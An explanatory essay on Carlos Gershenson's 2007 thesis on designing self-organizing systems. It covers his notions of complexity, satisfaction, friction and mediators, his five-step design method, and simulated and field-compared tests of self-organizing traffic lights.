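# Carlos Gershenson's "Design and Control of Self-organizing Systems": friction, mediators and distributed control

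## The design problem and what Gershenson means by "self-organizing"

*Design and Control of Self-organizing Systems* (2007), the doctoral thesis of computer scientist Carlos Gershenson, proposes a general method for designing systems with many interacting parts, such as city traffic, a government office or a set of household devices. The designer arranges how the parts affect one another so that they find a solution themselves, and find a new one when circumstances change, rather than working out in advance what every part should do.

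Gershenson wrote the thesis at the Center Leo Apostel, an interdisciplinary centre of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, under Bart D'Hooghe and Francis Heylighen. His acknowledgements also name Diederik Aerts as a supervisor. Gershenson's web page for the thesis dates it 2 May 2007. The book based on it came out the same year. He announced an electronic edition that October in his blog post *New eBook* (2007), published by CopIt ArXives at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. The Brussels university's record of the book lists 188 pages. A paperback from LAP Lambert (2009) added the subtitle *Facing Complexity with Adaptation and Self-organization*.

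### Problems that keep changing

If a problem doesn't change, an engineer can calculate an exact answer that stays right. Gershenson is concerned with problems that do change, and gives the example of one that takes a supercomputer a week to solve. The wait matters little if the problem changes once a year, but if it changes every day, the answer fits a situation that is already a week old. A faster computer would handle more of these problems but not all of them, since the difficulty arises wherever the situation changes in less time than the calculation takes. He proposes building the elements of the system so that they search for the solution themselves and keep searching.

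He traces the problem to complexity. The word comes from the Latin *complexus*, "entwined". The parts of a complex system interact so closely that an observer can hardly deduce the behaviour of the whole from that of each part alone. Feedback makes this harder. On a stock exchange, a higher price normally reduces demand, which brings the price back down, but it also leads speculators to buy now because they expect the price to rise further. Where the delays vary, nobody can tell beforehand which effect will prevail.

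Gershenson gives no strict definition of complexity, because he sees no way of drawing a line between simple and complex systems that would hold in every context. He offers a working notion for comparing systems instead. The complexity of a system, C_sys, scales with four quantities:

- the number of elements, #E
- the number of interactions between them, #I
- the summed complexities of the elements, ΣC_e
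- the summed complexities of the interactions, ΣC_i

The complexity of an interaction is the number of ways two elements can interact. Other things being equal, a firm is more complex than its rival if it has more divisions, more employees in each division, more channels between divisions, or more dealings between individual people within those channels.

The notion is recursive because each element has its own complexity, so anyone comparing two firms must first decide where to stop counting, for example at the employee. It also captures structure better than behaviour. Gershenson points out that a damped pendulum under a periodic push has very few parts but can still move chaotically. A system with a low count may therefore still be hard to predict or control.

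### Control, from the thermostat upwards

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, treats control as keeping certain variables within acceptable bounds despite disturbances. A thermostat, the standard example, switches on the heating when the room falls below a set temperature. It does not represent why the room cooled, and does not need to, because an open window and a cold night call for the same response. Gershenson extends the point to a central bank, which can raise interest rates against an overheating economy whatever the mixture of causes.

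This kind of control depends on having enough different responses. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, stated this requirement in his law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that a regulator that reacts in the same way to two different disturbances will end up with two different results, so complete control takes at least as many responses as there are disturbances. If eight disturbances can strike a system, each needing its own remedy, a regulator with only two actions can at best narrow eight possible outcomes to four. A designer who lists the responses in advance must therefore foresee the disturbances, and in a complex system no designer can foresee them all.

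Gershenson names adaptation, anticipation and robustness as ways a system can still keep working. He relates each to a control mechanism in cybernetics. The example of a heated room in Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2001) makes the correspondence easy to follow.

Adaptation is a change in the system's behaviour in response to a change in its situation, and it corresponds to feedback. The thermostat acts on an error that has already occurred, but that error is usually small because most deviations grow gradually and a sensitive thermostat can respond to a tenth of a degree.

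With anticipation, a system changes its behaviour before a disturbance affects it, as when a sensor outside the house starts the heating before the cold gets in. Cyberneticists call this feedforward. It is necessary when a disturbance arrives too suddenly to be corrected afterwards, but it goes wrong whenever the forecast leaves something out, such as someone lighting the oven in the meantime. Without feedback to correct them, such errors accumulate.

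Robustness is the capacity to keep functioning under disturbance. It resembles the buffering of a thick wall, which is passive and cannot by itself keep a room warmer than the average temperature outside. Gershenson finds several sources of robustness in larger systems. Separate modules stop damage from spreading, and spare copies of an element can replace one that fails. Elements with different structures may be able to do the same job, or several components may share a function and compensate for one another. He expects a successful design to combine these sources of robustness with adaptation and anticipation, since a system that breaks at the first shock cannot adapt to it.

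A thermostat has one variable to regulate, but a city or a firm has many, and each affects the others. Gershenson turns to self-organization to steer such systems, by which he means keeping their variables within bounds without dictating what each element does.

### A way of describing systems

W. Ross Ashby made the first sustained use of "self-organizing" in print in 1947, sixty years before Gershenson's thesis, according to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Shalizi adds that by 1962 Ashby was arguing that, strictly speaking, nothing organizes itself. Ashby meant by "organization" the rule that carries a system from its present state to its next one. He reasoned that if this rule seems to change with the system's state, it is part of a larger rule that doesn't change, and if an outside input changes it, the system has not organized itself.

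Gershenson reaches a similarly deflationary result by a different route. Drawing on his 2003 paper with Heylighen, *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, he begins with the common idea that a system organizes itself when its order increases without an outside agent imposing it. On this view, order is the opposite of entropy. Statistical entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about the state of a system. It is defined as H = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), where P(s) is the probability of state s. It is highest when all states are equally likely and zero when one state is certain.

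Suppose a system has four possible states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, whose probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. An observer may record all four states, or may group them in pairs and record only the pair.

| What the observer records | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four states | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.72 | 1.97 |
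| A (a1 or a2) against B (b1 or b2) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 0.97 |
| A′ (a1 or b1) against B′ (a2 or b2) | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 |

An observer of all four states sees disorder increase. An observer who records only the letter sees a slight gain in order, and one who records only the number sees a marked loss. The letter and the number are independent of each other in both distributions, so the entropy of the four states is the letter's entropy plus the number's, which is 1 + 0.72 = 1.72 before and 0.97 + 1 = 1.97 after.

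The same thing happens in less artificial cases. When scattered, motionless agents gather into a swarm, their positions become more concentrated and their velocities more varied, so the entropy of their positions falls while the entropy of their velocities rises. Gershenson and Heylighen also give a general condition for processes that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. For each state, they add up the probabilities of entering it from every state, including itself. If every total equals one, entropy can never fall. If the totals differ, the process is biased towards some states, and entropy can fall from a suitable starting point. For example, if A turns into B one time in five and B never changes, the totals are 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, and an even split between the two becomes 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, as in the second row of the table. Most processes have this kind of bias,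 so most will look self-organizing to an observer who picks the right variables and starting point.

Gershenson takes organization to be structure with a purpose, so low entropy alone is not enough, and the purpose also comes from the observer. He borrows an example from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, in which ice cream is moved from the freezer to a warm room. In the thesis, the ice cream becomes physically more ordered as it reaches equilibrium with the room, but disorganizes with respect to its purpose because it loses its icy consistency. *Self-Organizing Systems* (2024), a later restatement, reverses the example. There the ice cream becomes physically disordered as its entropy rises, but organizes itself as something to eat because it approaches a pleasant temperature. The two opposite readings illustrate his claim that organization depends on the observer. Even a gas spreading evenly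 through its container counts as self-organizing if an observer calls the even spread "ordered".

Gershenson concludes that self-organization is a way of describing systems rather than a class of systems. A sphere that is half black and half white can look black from one side and white from the other, and both descriptions are correct as long as the observers say where they stood. He does not consider all descriptions equally good, though, and experience shows which ones are useful for which purpose.

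### Whether the notion excludes anything

The term "self-organizing" fits melting ice cream and an ideal gas, so it seems to exclude nothing. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019), a review that Gershenson wrote with three colleagues, concedes that researchers have often stretched the concept too far, but responds that biology has made progress without an agreed definition of life.

Shalizi goes further and wants a test for self-organization, because some cases are doubtful. His notebook page *Self-Organization* (1997) lists turbulence, ecosystems and financial markets as examples. Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger proposed a test in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* (2004). They measure how much information about a system's past an observer needs to predict its future as well as possible. This quantity is zero for both complete disorder and complete uniformity.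 If it rises over time, and outside agents do not account for all of the rise, the system has organized itself. They reject falling entropy as the criterion because some physical systems at low temperature have very low entropy but no discernible organization, and some biological self-organization proceeds by increasing entropy.

They tried the measure on cellular automata, grids of cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. They ran each of four settings 30 times from a random start, and the measure rose every time and then levelled off. It was highest for the setting that produces spiral waves, which also looks the most organized.

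This is a real objection to Gershenson and Heylighen, whose table of entropies shows the weakness of entropy as a measure at least as clearly as it shows the role of the observer. Shalizi and colleagues describe their quantity as a characteristic of the system rather than of any particular model. An observer must still choose which variables to record, but the result depends far less on personal judgment. However, when a system receives structured input from outside, Shalizi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the rise in their quantity comes from the system itself. An engineer would need the test to work in exactly such cases, including when the input is city traffic.

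Gershenson asks when it is useful to describe a system as self-organizing, rather than which systems are self-organizing. His practical notion of the term covers systems whose parts interact to produce a function or behaviour of the whole and keep doing so as things change. No single element or small group imposes the function. He argues that the description is useful when the solution to a problem is unknown beforehand or keeps changing. The parts of an ordinary car together perform a function, driving, but they do not change their behaviour over time, so calling the car self-organizing adds nothing. The description is useful for a swarm of robots because each robot can change what it does as the situation changes.

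A fleet of robots under one central computer could also change its behaviour from moment to moment, but it would not be self-organizing, because one element would impose the function. In an article written in 2024 and published in *npj Complexity* in 2025, Gershenson explicitly contrasts self-organizing systems with centralized ones. He also contrasts them with merely distributed ones, in which each element does its share of a divided task without needing to interact with the others. He adds that the label is superfluous when a single level of description suffices. For example, describing a population as self-organizing does not help someone who only wants to know its average height.

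The practical notion excludes some systems once someone has decided what the elements are and what the system is for. A physicist studying a gas may have no good reason to prefer one answer, but an engineer's job usually determines both. In traffic control, the elements are vehicles and signals, and the purpose is to keep traffic flowing. The notion's dependence on an observer is therefore much less of a problem for design than it first appears. A system can still count as self-organizing and perform badly. Its performance depends on what Gershenson calls mediators, the rules or devices that reduce the harm its parts do to one another, and the designer has to measure performance separately.

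The thesis presents the method before its three case studies, on traffic lights, bureaucracies and communicating household devices, but Gershenson states that he had developed most of the work on traffic lights and devices earlier and abstracted the method from it. In his list of papers, the one on devices is from 2004 and the one on traffic lights from 2005, while *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems* followed in 2006. The original traffic-light study can therefore illustrate the method but cannot count as an independent test of it.

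## Satisfaction, friction and mediators

To measure how well a self-organizing system performs, Gershenson describes the system and each of its parts as agents. He defines an agent as a description of an entity that acts on its environment, such as a trader acting on a market or a school of fish acting on a coral reef. An observer ascribes goals to each agent, and the agent's satisfaction, σ, is the degree to which it has reached them, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

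Satisfaction in this sense does not require feelings. In *A Novel Antifragility Measure Based on Satisfaction* (2018), Pineda, Kim and Gershenson applied it to random Boolean networks, simple models of gene regulation whose nodes switch on and off by fixed rules. They "arbitrarily" gave the nodes the goal of balancing change with regularity, then flipped nodes at random to see whether σ rose or fell. It rose most in the most static networks, because the flips added change they had lacked. If the goal had been regularity alone, the same flips would have lowered σ.

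### From the parts to the whole

The satisfaction of a system depends on the satisfactions of its n elements:

σ_sys = f(σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ, w₀, w₁, …, wₙ)

The weights w₁ to wₙ represent how much each element matters to the whole, and w₀ is a constant offset. If the elements are alike and interact linearly, w₀ is zero, every other weight is 1/n, and σ_sys is the average of the elements' satisfactions. In a mixed system, f may be nonlinear. On a production line, for instance, the slowest station may determine the output however well the others do.

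Gershenson admits he has no complete answer to how a designer should find f and the weights. The designer can approximate f numerically, or "lesion" the system, as biologists do with nervous systems, by removing or altering an element and observing how σ_sys changes. He calls a system fragile if a small change in one element's satisfaction changes σ_sys by at least as much. Lesioning can mislead when a system has redundant elements. If either of two pumps can do the whole job, removing one changes nothing, and an engineer who tests them one at a time would give both a weight of zero. The function f may also change as the system evolves. Gershenson thinks its exact form matters little as long as the designer can find conflicts and reduce them without creating new ones.

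### Mediators

Maximizing each element's satisfaction is not enough when some elements gain at the expense of others, so the designer also has to work on their interactions. Gershenson calls whatever arbitrates among the elements a mediator. Its role is to reduce friction (interactions in which one element gains less than others lose) and promote synergy (interactions that benefit the system as a whole). A mediator may be imposed from above, like traffic law, or develop from below, like many social norms. It may also be an aspect of the system or part of its environment. For example, a column near the exit of a crowded hall can help people leave by keeping them from blocking one another.

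Traffic rules mediate between drivers who compete for space. Countries differ on which side of the road to use, but either convention works if everybody follows it. Gershenson (2019), in *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, adds that people should change rules that fail to reduce conflict. He also describes a trial at Balderas station in the Mexico City metro in December 2016. Signs on the platform showed roughly where the train doors would open, with a request to leave room for people getting off. Passengers began to queue, which the researchers had neither suggested nor expected, and several other busy stations later adopted the signs. The signs changed how passengers affected one another without changing the passengers, and Gershenson has since proposed the same approach for teachers, politicians and businesspeople, whom a designer cannot replace either.

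Ant colony optimization, a method for finding short routes through a network, has a mediator in the environment. Each simulated ant looks for a path to a goal and tends to follow other ants' pheromone trails. The pheromone evaporates, so it fades from long paths and builds up on short ones, which then attract more ants. Gershenson treats an ant's satisfaction as inversely proportional to the length of its path. The ants do not compete for resources, so there is no real friction to remove. The pheromone creates synergy by making one ant's success useful to the rest.

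His third example is PageRank, the method Google introduced for ranking web pages. A page's value depends on the values of the pages that link to it. Gershenson equates a page's satisfaction with its PageRank and the search engine's satisfaction with the usefulness of its results. He argues that PageRank prevents friction because a page cannot raise its own value or lower another's. Its owner can only cooperate by exchanging links or act altruistically by linking to useful pages. Some owners cheat by creating useless pages that link to a favoured one, and Google removes those pages when it detects them.

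This overstates what PageRank prevents, since it limits selfish behaviour but does not rule it out. A page's value is the share of time that an imaginary surfer would spend on it while following links at random and occasionally jumping to another page. An owner can raise a page's value by linking to pages that soon lead the surfer back. *Maximizing PageRank via outlinks* (2007) cites simulations by Sydow in which well-chosen outgoing links significantly improved a page's ranking, and it derives an optimal linking strategy for a whole website. *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization* (2010) also cites earlier work on collusion between pages as a good way to improve PageRank. Because the shares always add up to one, whatever one page gains, others lose, so any synergy has to appear in the users' results.

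### The friction formula

Gershenson measures the friction φ that agent i causes in the rest of the system as

φᵢ = (−Δσᵢ − Δσ_sys(n − 1)) / n

where Δσᵢ is the change in the agent's own satisfaction and Δσ_sys the change in the system's. The result lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means friction and a negative one synergy. In words, he defines friction as a gain for one element that causes a greater loss to others.

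The formula and the words do not always agree. Consider an example that is not Gershenson's, with four equally weighted agents, one of which gains 0.4 while the other three lose 0.2 each. The three losers together lose 0.6, which is more than the winner gains, so this should count as friction. The outcome depends on what Δσ_sys stands for:

| Meaning of Δσ_sys | Δσ_sys | φ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
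| Mean change of all four agents | (0.4 − 0.6)/4 = −0.05 | (−0.4 + 0.15)/4 = −0.0625 | Synergy |
| Mean change of the other three | −0.6/3 = −0.2 | (−0.4 + 0.6)/4 = +0.05 | Friction |

Taking the mean of all four follows Gershenson's own definition of σ_sys for equal weights, but it can yield synergy when the system has become worse off. This is because the mean already includes the winner's gain, and the formula adds it again. For φ to be positive, the other agents' total losses must exceed two and a third times the gain with four agents, and about twice the gain with very many. Taking the mean of the other three fits the verbal definition and explains the factor n − 1, which turns their mean back into their total. Gershenson probably intended this reading, although his notation suggests the mean of all four. The same formula appears in his 2006 paper on the method, so it did not arise from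 a misprint in the thesis.

In *The Sigma Profile*, Gershenson (2008) defines friction more simply. The friction between two agents A and B is φ = (−Δσ_A − Δσ_B)/2, and the friction in a group is the negative of the average change in satisfaction. This definition also gives +0.05 in the example above. For two agents, the thesis formula reduces to the pairwise one if Δσ_sys stands for the other agent's change in satisfaction.

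Neither version shows what caused the changes. A storm that lowered every agent's satisfaction by 0.1 would count as friction of 0.1 from each agent, so the designer still has to compare what happens with and without an agent's action. Zero friction does not rule out conflict either, as Gershenson points out, because one agent may be taking what another loses.

### What the main premise claims

The method's main premise is that less friction between the elements makes the system more satisfied. Gershenson writes that this follows "because that is precisely how friction is defined". He is right under the 2008 definition with equal weights, where friction is the change in σ_sys with its sign reversed. But an engineer can't learn anything about traffic or offices from a premise that is true by definition.

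Gershenson accepted part of this objection from the start. In 2006 he wrote that maximizing the satisfaction of individual elements, by adjusting their behaviour and relations, maximizes the system's satisfaction, and he called this a "useful tautology". In the thesis, he omits that sentence from his account of the framework and calls the claim about friction a "useful tautology" instead. In the conclusion, he warns designers against trying to raise the elements' satisfaction directly. *Towards Self-organizing Bureaucracies*, the basis for his chapter on government offices, also claims that a system should be fully satisfied if all its agents fulfil their goals. That may be true, but where a clerk's goals conflict with a minister's, there may be no arrangement that satisfies both.

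Gershenson defends the premise by arguing that observers describe the agents' goals according to what they want the system to do, so the goals of the parts and the whole are linked from the start. If an element keeps harming the system while satisfying itself, he no longer counts it as part of the system. For example, he would rather describe a cancer cell as a parasite than as part of the body. This protects the premise from counterexamples, but it doesn't help a traffic engineer, because reckless drivers are still on the road however they are classified.

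The prisoner's dilemma shows why it still matters whether a designer reduces friction or raises each agent's satisfaction. In the version in *The Sigma Profile*, a player who cooperates takes a loss to give the other a larger gain, and a player who defects does neither. The table uses a loss of 0.1 and a gain of 0.2.

| Choices | Change for A | Change for B | Friction | Sum for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
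| Both cooperate | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| A defects, B cooperates | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.05 | +0.1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 0.1 more by defecting, and the same holds for B. If both therefore defect, they end up with nothing, although cooperation would have given them 0.2 in total. Gershenson takes the game as a case where lower friction means a more satisfied system, but the last two columns necessarily agree because he defines the system's satisfaction here as the sum of the players'. The game does show that pursuing each part's satisfaction separately can lead away from the best state of the whole. It does not show which mediator would get the players to cooperate.

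The answer can also change with the period over which satisfaction is measured. A change that lowers satisfaction now may raise it later, and a system that rejects every short-term loss can get stuck in a mediocre state. The thesis therefore suggests adding up σ over an interval, which the designer should choose based on how fast the problem changes. In the repeated version of the dilemma, Gershenson assumes that players always cooperate or always defect, and that a player with negative satisfaction can give nothing more. A defector then collects 0.2 once, while mutual cooperation brings each player 0.1 per round and overtakes defection after the second. This result depends on the victim running out of resources, because a defector who could keep exploiting the victim would stay ahead.

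The premise becomes testable once the designer identifies friction by something other than a fall in σ_sys. *When slower is faster* (Gershenson and Helbing, 2015) collects cases in which a system does worse as its parts try to do better. For example, when a pedestrian steps into a road without a crossing and forces a car to slow down, others follow, and a queue of cars builds up. When the cars move again, they leave no gap until the whole queue has passed, so pedestrians wait longer on average than if everyone had waited for a natural gap. In a semiconductor plant, leaving the wafers slightly longer in their chemical baths made it easier to coordinate the gripper that moves them, and throughput rose by 30 percent.

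These cases support the idea that restraint in the parts can benefit the whole, but only under certain conditions. According to Gershenson and Helbing, there must be an instability that grows until the system settles into an overloaded, inefficient state. For example, pushing slows an evacuation through narrow doors but speeds it up if the doors are wide enough.

The signs used to detect friction can be misleading. In *Self-organizing urban transportation systems* (2009), Gershenson detects friction in public transport from unstable intervals between vehicles, because some vehicles then fill up while others run idle. Equal intervals minimize waiting at stations, but Gershenson and Helbing report that keeping them equal makes vehicles idle or leave passengers behind. With a method that adapts to demand at each station, passengers wait longer on the platform but arrive sooner than they would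 with equal intervals.

One of Gershenson's early simulations contradicted his expectations. He gave cars on a freeway flocking rules so that they would form platoons, groups that travel together. The rules caused oscillations that slowed traffic, and "selfish" cars that drove as fast as they could did best. The flocking rules had, by definition, failed to reduce friction, but he learned this only by measuring speed. A designer who follows the premise knows to look for harmful interactions, but still has to test whether a particular remedy works.

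### Ten ways to mediate

Gershenson lists six ways to reduce friction when agent B harms agent A, and four ways to increase synergy.

| Aim | Way | What happens | His example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less friction | Tolerance | A changes so that B harms it less | An animal lets a newcomer into its territory, or gives the territory up |
| Less friction | Courtesy | B changes so as not to harm A | The newcomer looks for another territory |
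| Less friction | Compromise | Both change | The two animals share the territory |
| Less friction | Imposition | A mediator forces B to change | Dominant males police some primate groups |
| Less friction | Eradication | A mediator removes B | The immune system destroys cells that the body does not need |
| Less friction | Apoptosis | B destroys itself | Cells undergo programmed death |
| More synergy | Cooperation | Agents adapt their behaviour for the benefit of the whole | Animals hunt in groups |
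| More synergy | Individualism | An agent benefits itself and thereby the system | A successful company provides jobs and taxes |
| More synergy | Altruism | An agent gives up satisfaction for the system | Philanthropists give away part of their fortunes |
| More synergy | Exploitation | Something forces an agent to give up satisfaction for the system | Slavery and colonialism profited imperialist nations |

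The list shows that a mediator serves the system first. Gershenson says that it will not necessarily maximize the agents' satisfaction. He gives slavery as an example, and his only reservation is that the slaves' satisfaction is low. For altruism, however, he requires that the system gain more than the altruist loses. He also advises choosing ways of reducing friction that do not make some agents lose more than others gain.

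Whether exploitation passes such a test depends on the weights. Suppose one slave owner gains 0.4 and three slaves lose 0.2 each, the same numbers as in the friction example. With equal weights, σ_sys falls by 0.05. If the owner has a weight of 0.7 and each slave 0.1, σ_sys rises by 0.22 and the arrangement counts as synergy. The right weights cannot be derived from the formulas, so whoever chooses them makes the moral judgment. The framework also does not prevent some agents from ending up far less satisfied than others. Gershenson asks whether evening out satisfaction among agents would help, since it might make a system more stable and less prone to conflict, but he does not test the idea.

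### When an element would be better off alone

The thesis does contain a measure that can reveal exploitation. An element's dependence is the difference between its satisfaction within the system, σᵢ, and its satisfaction in isolation, σ̃ᵢ:

ε = σᵢ − σ̃ᵢ

If an element's dependence, ε, is negative, the element would do better alone, and Gershenson describes it as "enslaved" by the system. The system's integration, τ, is the average of its elements' dependences. As the elements lose the ability to reach their goals alone, the system becomes more of a single unit, as happened with the cells of multicellular organisms. Gershenson holds that systems with negative integration are not viable and that evolution tends to increase τ.

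However, integration is an average, so it can be positive even when most members would be better off alone. For example, if the slave owner has a dependence of +0.8 and the three slaves have −0.2 each, integration is +0.05. Dependence also rises when life outside gets worse. A ruler who destroyed every other source of food would make his subjects more dependent without treating them any better. Isolation may also be the wrong comparison for people, because their realistic alternative is often a fairer society. Someone who would starve alone has a positive ε even under harsh exploitation.

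In 2008 Gershenson simulated creatures that feed, reproduce and may join groups, and varied how much energy group membership saved them. He measured the system's satisfaction as the share of creatures in the largest group, so some rise was to be expected as the energy savings grew, and it did rise. The creatures' own satisfaction, measured by their energy, fell, yet more of them survived. The thesis had explained evolution towards integration by arguing that higher satisfaction improves the chances of survival. Gershenson concluded from the simulation that high satisfaction does not imply survival, and that groups can persist while "enslaving" their members. A designer therefore has to measure the elements' satisfaction separately, because a system can persist without serving them well.

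## The five design steps and their test on traffic lights

Gershenson's method has five steps: representation, modeling, simulation, application and evaluation. The designer begins with the requirements, meaning what the system should do, and may return to any earlier step.

In the representation step, the designer decides what the elements of the system are. Gershenson advises treating variables that interact constantly as one element, so that few interactions remain between elements. He also advises describing the system on at least two levels. In a university, for example, researchers make up groups and groups make up institutes, each with its own goals. If the description has very few elements or interactions, conventional engineering may serve better. If it has too many, the designer should simplify it.

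Modeling means devising the control mechanism, the mediator that will reduce friction between the elements. This mechanism must be internal to the system and distributed among its parts. The designer also weighs trade-offs. Ten agents that can all do the same ten tasks form a robust system. If each agent has ten tasks of its own, the system can do a hundred, but it loses ten of them whenever one agent fails. The designer also decides how much of the problem to leave to the environment. For example, a robot in a labyrinth can carry a map or follow the walls.

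In simulation, the designer compares several mechanisms with each other and with conventional ones, first in an abstract setting and then in more detail. In application, the designer puts the chosen mechanism into the real system, preferably after a pilot study. In evaluation, the designer compares the new system with the old one, and continues evaluating as long as the requirements keep changing.

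The designer may return to an earlier step at any point because nobody can deduce the behaviour of a complex system from its model without running it. Some software engineers also work in cycles, but they finish a working version before starting the next cycle. In Gershenson's method, the designer can go straight back to modeling or representation after a disappointing simulation.

Gershenson compares the steps to those of iterative software development and writes that "the novelty of the methodology lies in the vocabulary" for describing self-organizing systems. In his 2006 paper on the method, he likewise said he was suggesting no new solutions, only another way of thinking about them.

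He also compares the method with two similar proposals. Capera and colleagues (2003) have designers avoid "non-cooperative" situations, whereas Gershenson counts cooperation as only one of several ways to reduce friction or promote synergy. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005) also build on self-organization, but only for software made up of interacting agents, while his method is meant for any domain. Any system can be described as a group of agents, so this generality does not show that the method is useful. Gershenson accepts that only applying the method will show when it helps.

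### A rule for switching the lights

For traffic, Gershenson chose two levels, the cars and the city. A car is fully satisfied if it travels at the permitted speed without stopping and has zero satisfaction if it stops forever. The city's satisfaction depends on the average speed and waiting time of all cars and on the share of cars standing still. The control mechanism had to keep cars from arriving at a crossing at the same time.

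His first idea, which he mentions only in passing, failed. The second, called *sotl-request*, keeps a running total at each crossing. At every time step, the controller adds the number of cars within a set distance of the red light, moving or stopped. When the total reaches a threshold, the green light on the other street turns yellow and then red, the waiting cars get green, and the total returns to zero. Gershenson's grid experiments used a threshold of 41. A single car standing at a red light would wait 41 time steps, but five cars would wait nine, by which point the total would be 45.

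Since single cars wait longest, others have time to catch up with them and form a platoon. A large enough platoon brings the total to the threshold before it reaches the crossing, so it can pass without stopping. The empty road between platoons leaves room for cars on the crossing street. After seeing this, Gershenson returned to the representation step and described the traffic lights as agents too, with the goal of getting rid of cars as quickly as possible.

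In dense traffic, *sotl-request* performed very badly. So many cars approached each red light that the total reached the threshold almost at once. The lights switched constantly, cars kept stopping at yellow, and platoons broke up. Gershenson therefore added a minimum green time of 20 steps and called the new version *sotl-phase*. He notes that a similar method had long been used at isolated crossings in the United Kingdom.

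Another version, *sotl-platoon*, also avoids cutting off the tail of a platoon. The lights do not switch while one or two cars are within four car lengths of their green light. They may switch if three or more cars are that close, because a long platoon could otherwise block the crossing street.

The lights exchange no messages. When one light releases a platoon, the cars drive to the next crossing and raise the total there. Gershenson compares this to social insects, which coordinate by changing their surroundings. The cars are the lights' surroundings, and they carry the information that a central computer would otherwise have to collect and send out.

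The vocabulary of friction and mediators fits this rule, but seems to have contributed little to its design. Gershenson first writes that the lights should reduce friction through compromise, then that lights and cars should cooperate, and later that platoons reduce friction by imposition. He added the minimum green time and the protection of platoon tails after watching simulated traffic. This supports his advice to move back and forth between the steps more than it supports the usefulness of the vocabulary.

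### Results in the grid and in Brussels

Gershenson first tested the lights on a ten-by-ten grid of single-lane streets. Cars drove only east or south, and those that left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. At some densities, all the cars eventually drove without stopping. He calls this result unrealistic because it depended on platoons circling the same streets until they no longer met.

He then let cars drive in four directions, leave the grid permanently, and turn at a crossing with 10 percent probability. Each run lasted 10,000 time steps and started with between 20 and 2,000 cars. *Sotl-platoon* did best overall. Compared with lights that did not respond to traffic, it led on average to 30 percent higher speeds, half as many stopped cars and one seventh of the waiting time. It also beat a simple responsive rule that switched the lights once three cars had queued, because that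 rule reacts only after cars have stopped.

These figures come from a single run at each density, with parameters Gershenson found by trial and error. Cars could enter the grid only when there was room, and he did not count the time they would have spent queuing outside, so the results understate delays in heavy traffic. On the earlier grid with circulating cars, the best method at very high density was a fixed cycle in which all lights switched in step. Gershenson suggested that a city might use *sotl-platoon* for light and medium traffic and perhaps the fixed cycle for heavy traffic.

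In August 2005 he presented his results to the office of the Brussels mobility minister. The region gave him traffic counts for the Wetstraat, or Rue de la Loi, a four-lane one-way avenue leading to the city centre. His student Seung Bae Cools built a more realistic simulation from these counts, which ranged from 120 cars an hour at night to 5,270 in the morning rush. The researchers estimated traffic on the side streets from their own field study.

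Cools, Gershenson and D'Hooghe compared *sotl-platoon* with the avenue's existing green wave, a fixed plan timed so that cars meet one green light after another. For each setting they averaged five simulated hours. Waiting fell to an average of 50 percent of its level under the green wave, ranging from 34 to 64 percent depending on the time of day. A trip without waiting took about a minute. Average waiting dropped from about one minute to half a minute, so total travel time fell by about 25 percent. They also published the study as *Self-organizing traffic lights* (2007).

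This was a better test than the grid because the traffic counts and the green wave were real. The thesis gives results only for the best parameters, but *sotl-platoon* beat the green wave over a wide range of parameters. However, the simulation had no pedestrians or cyclists, and the green wave did not respond to traffic. Gershenson did not compare his lights with leading adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS because many such systems were not public or would have taken too long to reproduce. No city had tried his lights on a street when he completed the thesis in 2007.

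### Later tests of the lights

*Modeling self-organizing traffic lights with elementary cellular automata* (Gershenson and Rosenblueth, 2009) addressed the method's weakness in heavy traffic. Gershenson and Rosenblueth represented streets as rows of cells, each empty or occupied by a car. In dense traffic, their version of the method prevented gridlock and coordinated the free spaces, which moved backwards as cars advanced into them. Gershenson later explained that, at high densities, the lights favour the street with more room beyond the crossing.

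*Self-organizing traffic lights at multiple-street intersections* (2011) extended the model to crossings of more than two streets and found close-to-optimal performance over a broad range of densities. According to the paper, the self-organizing lights could be expected to beat a green wave because they have sensors and the green wave does not. The same applies to the Brussels result, so a fairer test would compare self-organizing lights with other lights that have sensors.

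Day and Bullock (2016), two traffic engineers at Purdue University, made such a comparison in *Investigation of Self-Organizing Traffic Signal Control with Graphical Signal Performance Measures*. They first reproduced Gershenson's flowing platoons on a small looped network. Ordinary sensor-controlled lights also settled into a regular pattern there, though with more stops, so Day and Bullock concluded that the original result might depend closely on the loop.

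They then simulated ten crossings in the centre of Anderson, Indiana, running each scenario ten times. The competing lights followed a coordinated plan but could adjust their green times to arriving cars. Day and Bullock tested both systems with the traffic they had designed the plan for and with a different pattern. They also ran each test with and without time for pedestrians to cross during every green. The table gives the total delay in vehicle-hours per hour.

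| Traffic | Time for pedestrians | Coordinated plan | Self-organizing lights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | No | 53.1 | 32.8 | −38% |
| As planned | Yes | 40.9 | 56.7 | +39% |
| Changed | No | 113.4 | 50.0 | −56% |
| Changed | Yes | 75.6 | 71.4 | −6% |

Without pedestrians, the self-organizing lights completed a cycle in little more than half the time the plan took. Pedestrians need a minimum time to cross, which made the cycles nearly as long as the plan's and removed most of this advantage. Serving pedestrians in every green is an extreme case, and Day and Bullock expect better results from lights that handle pedestrians more cleverly.

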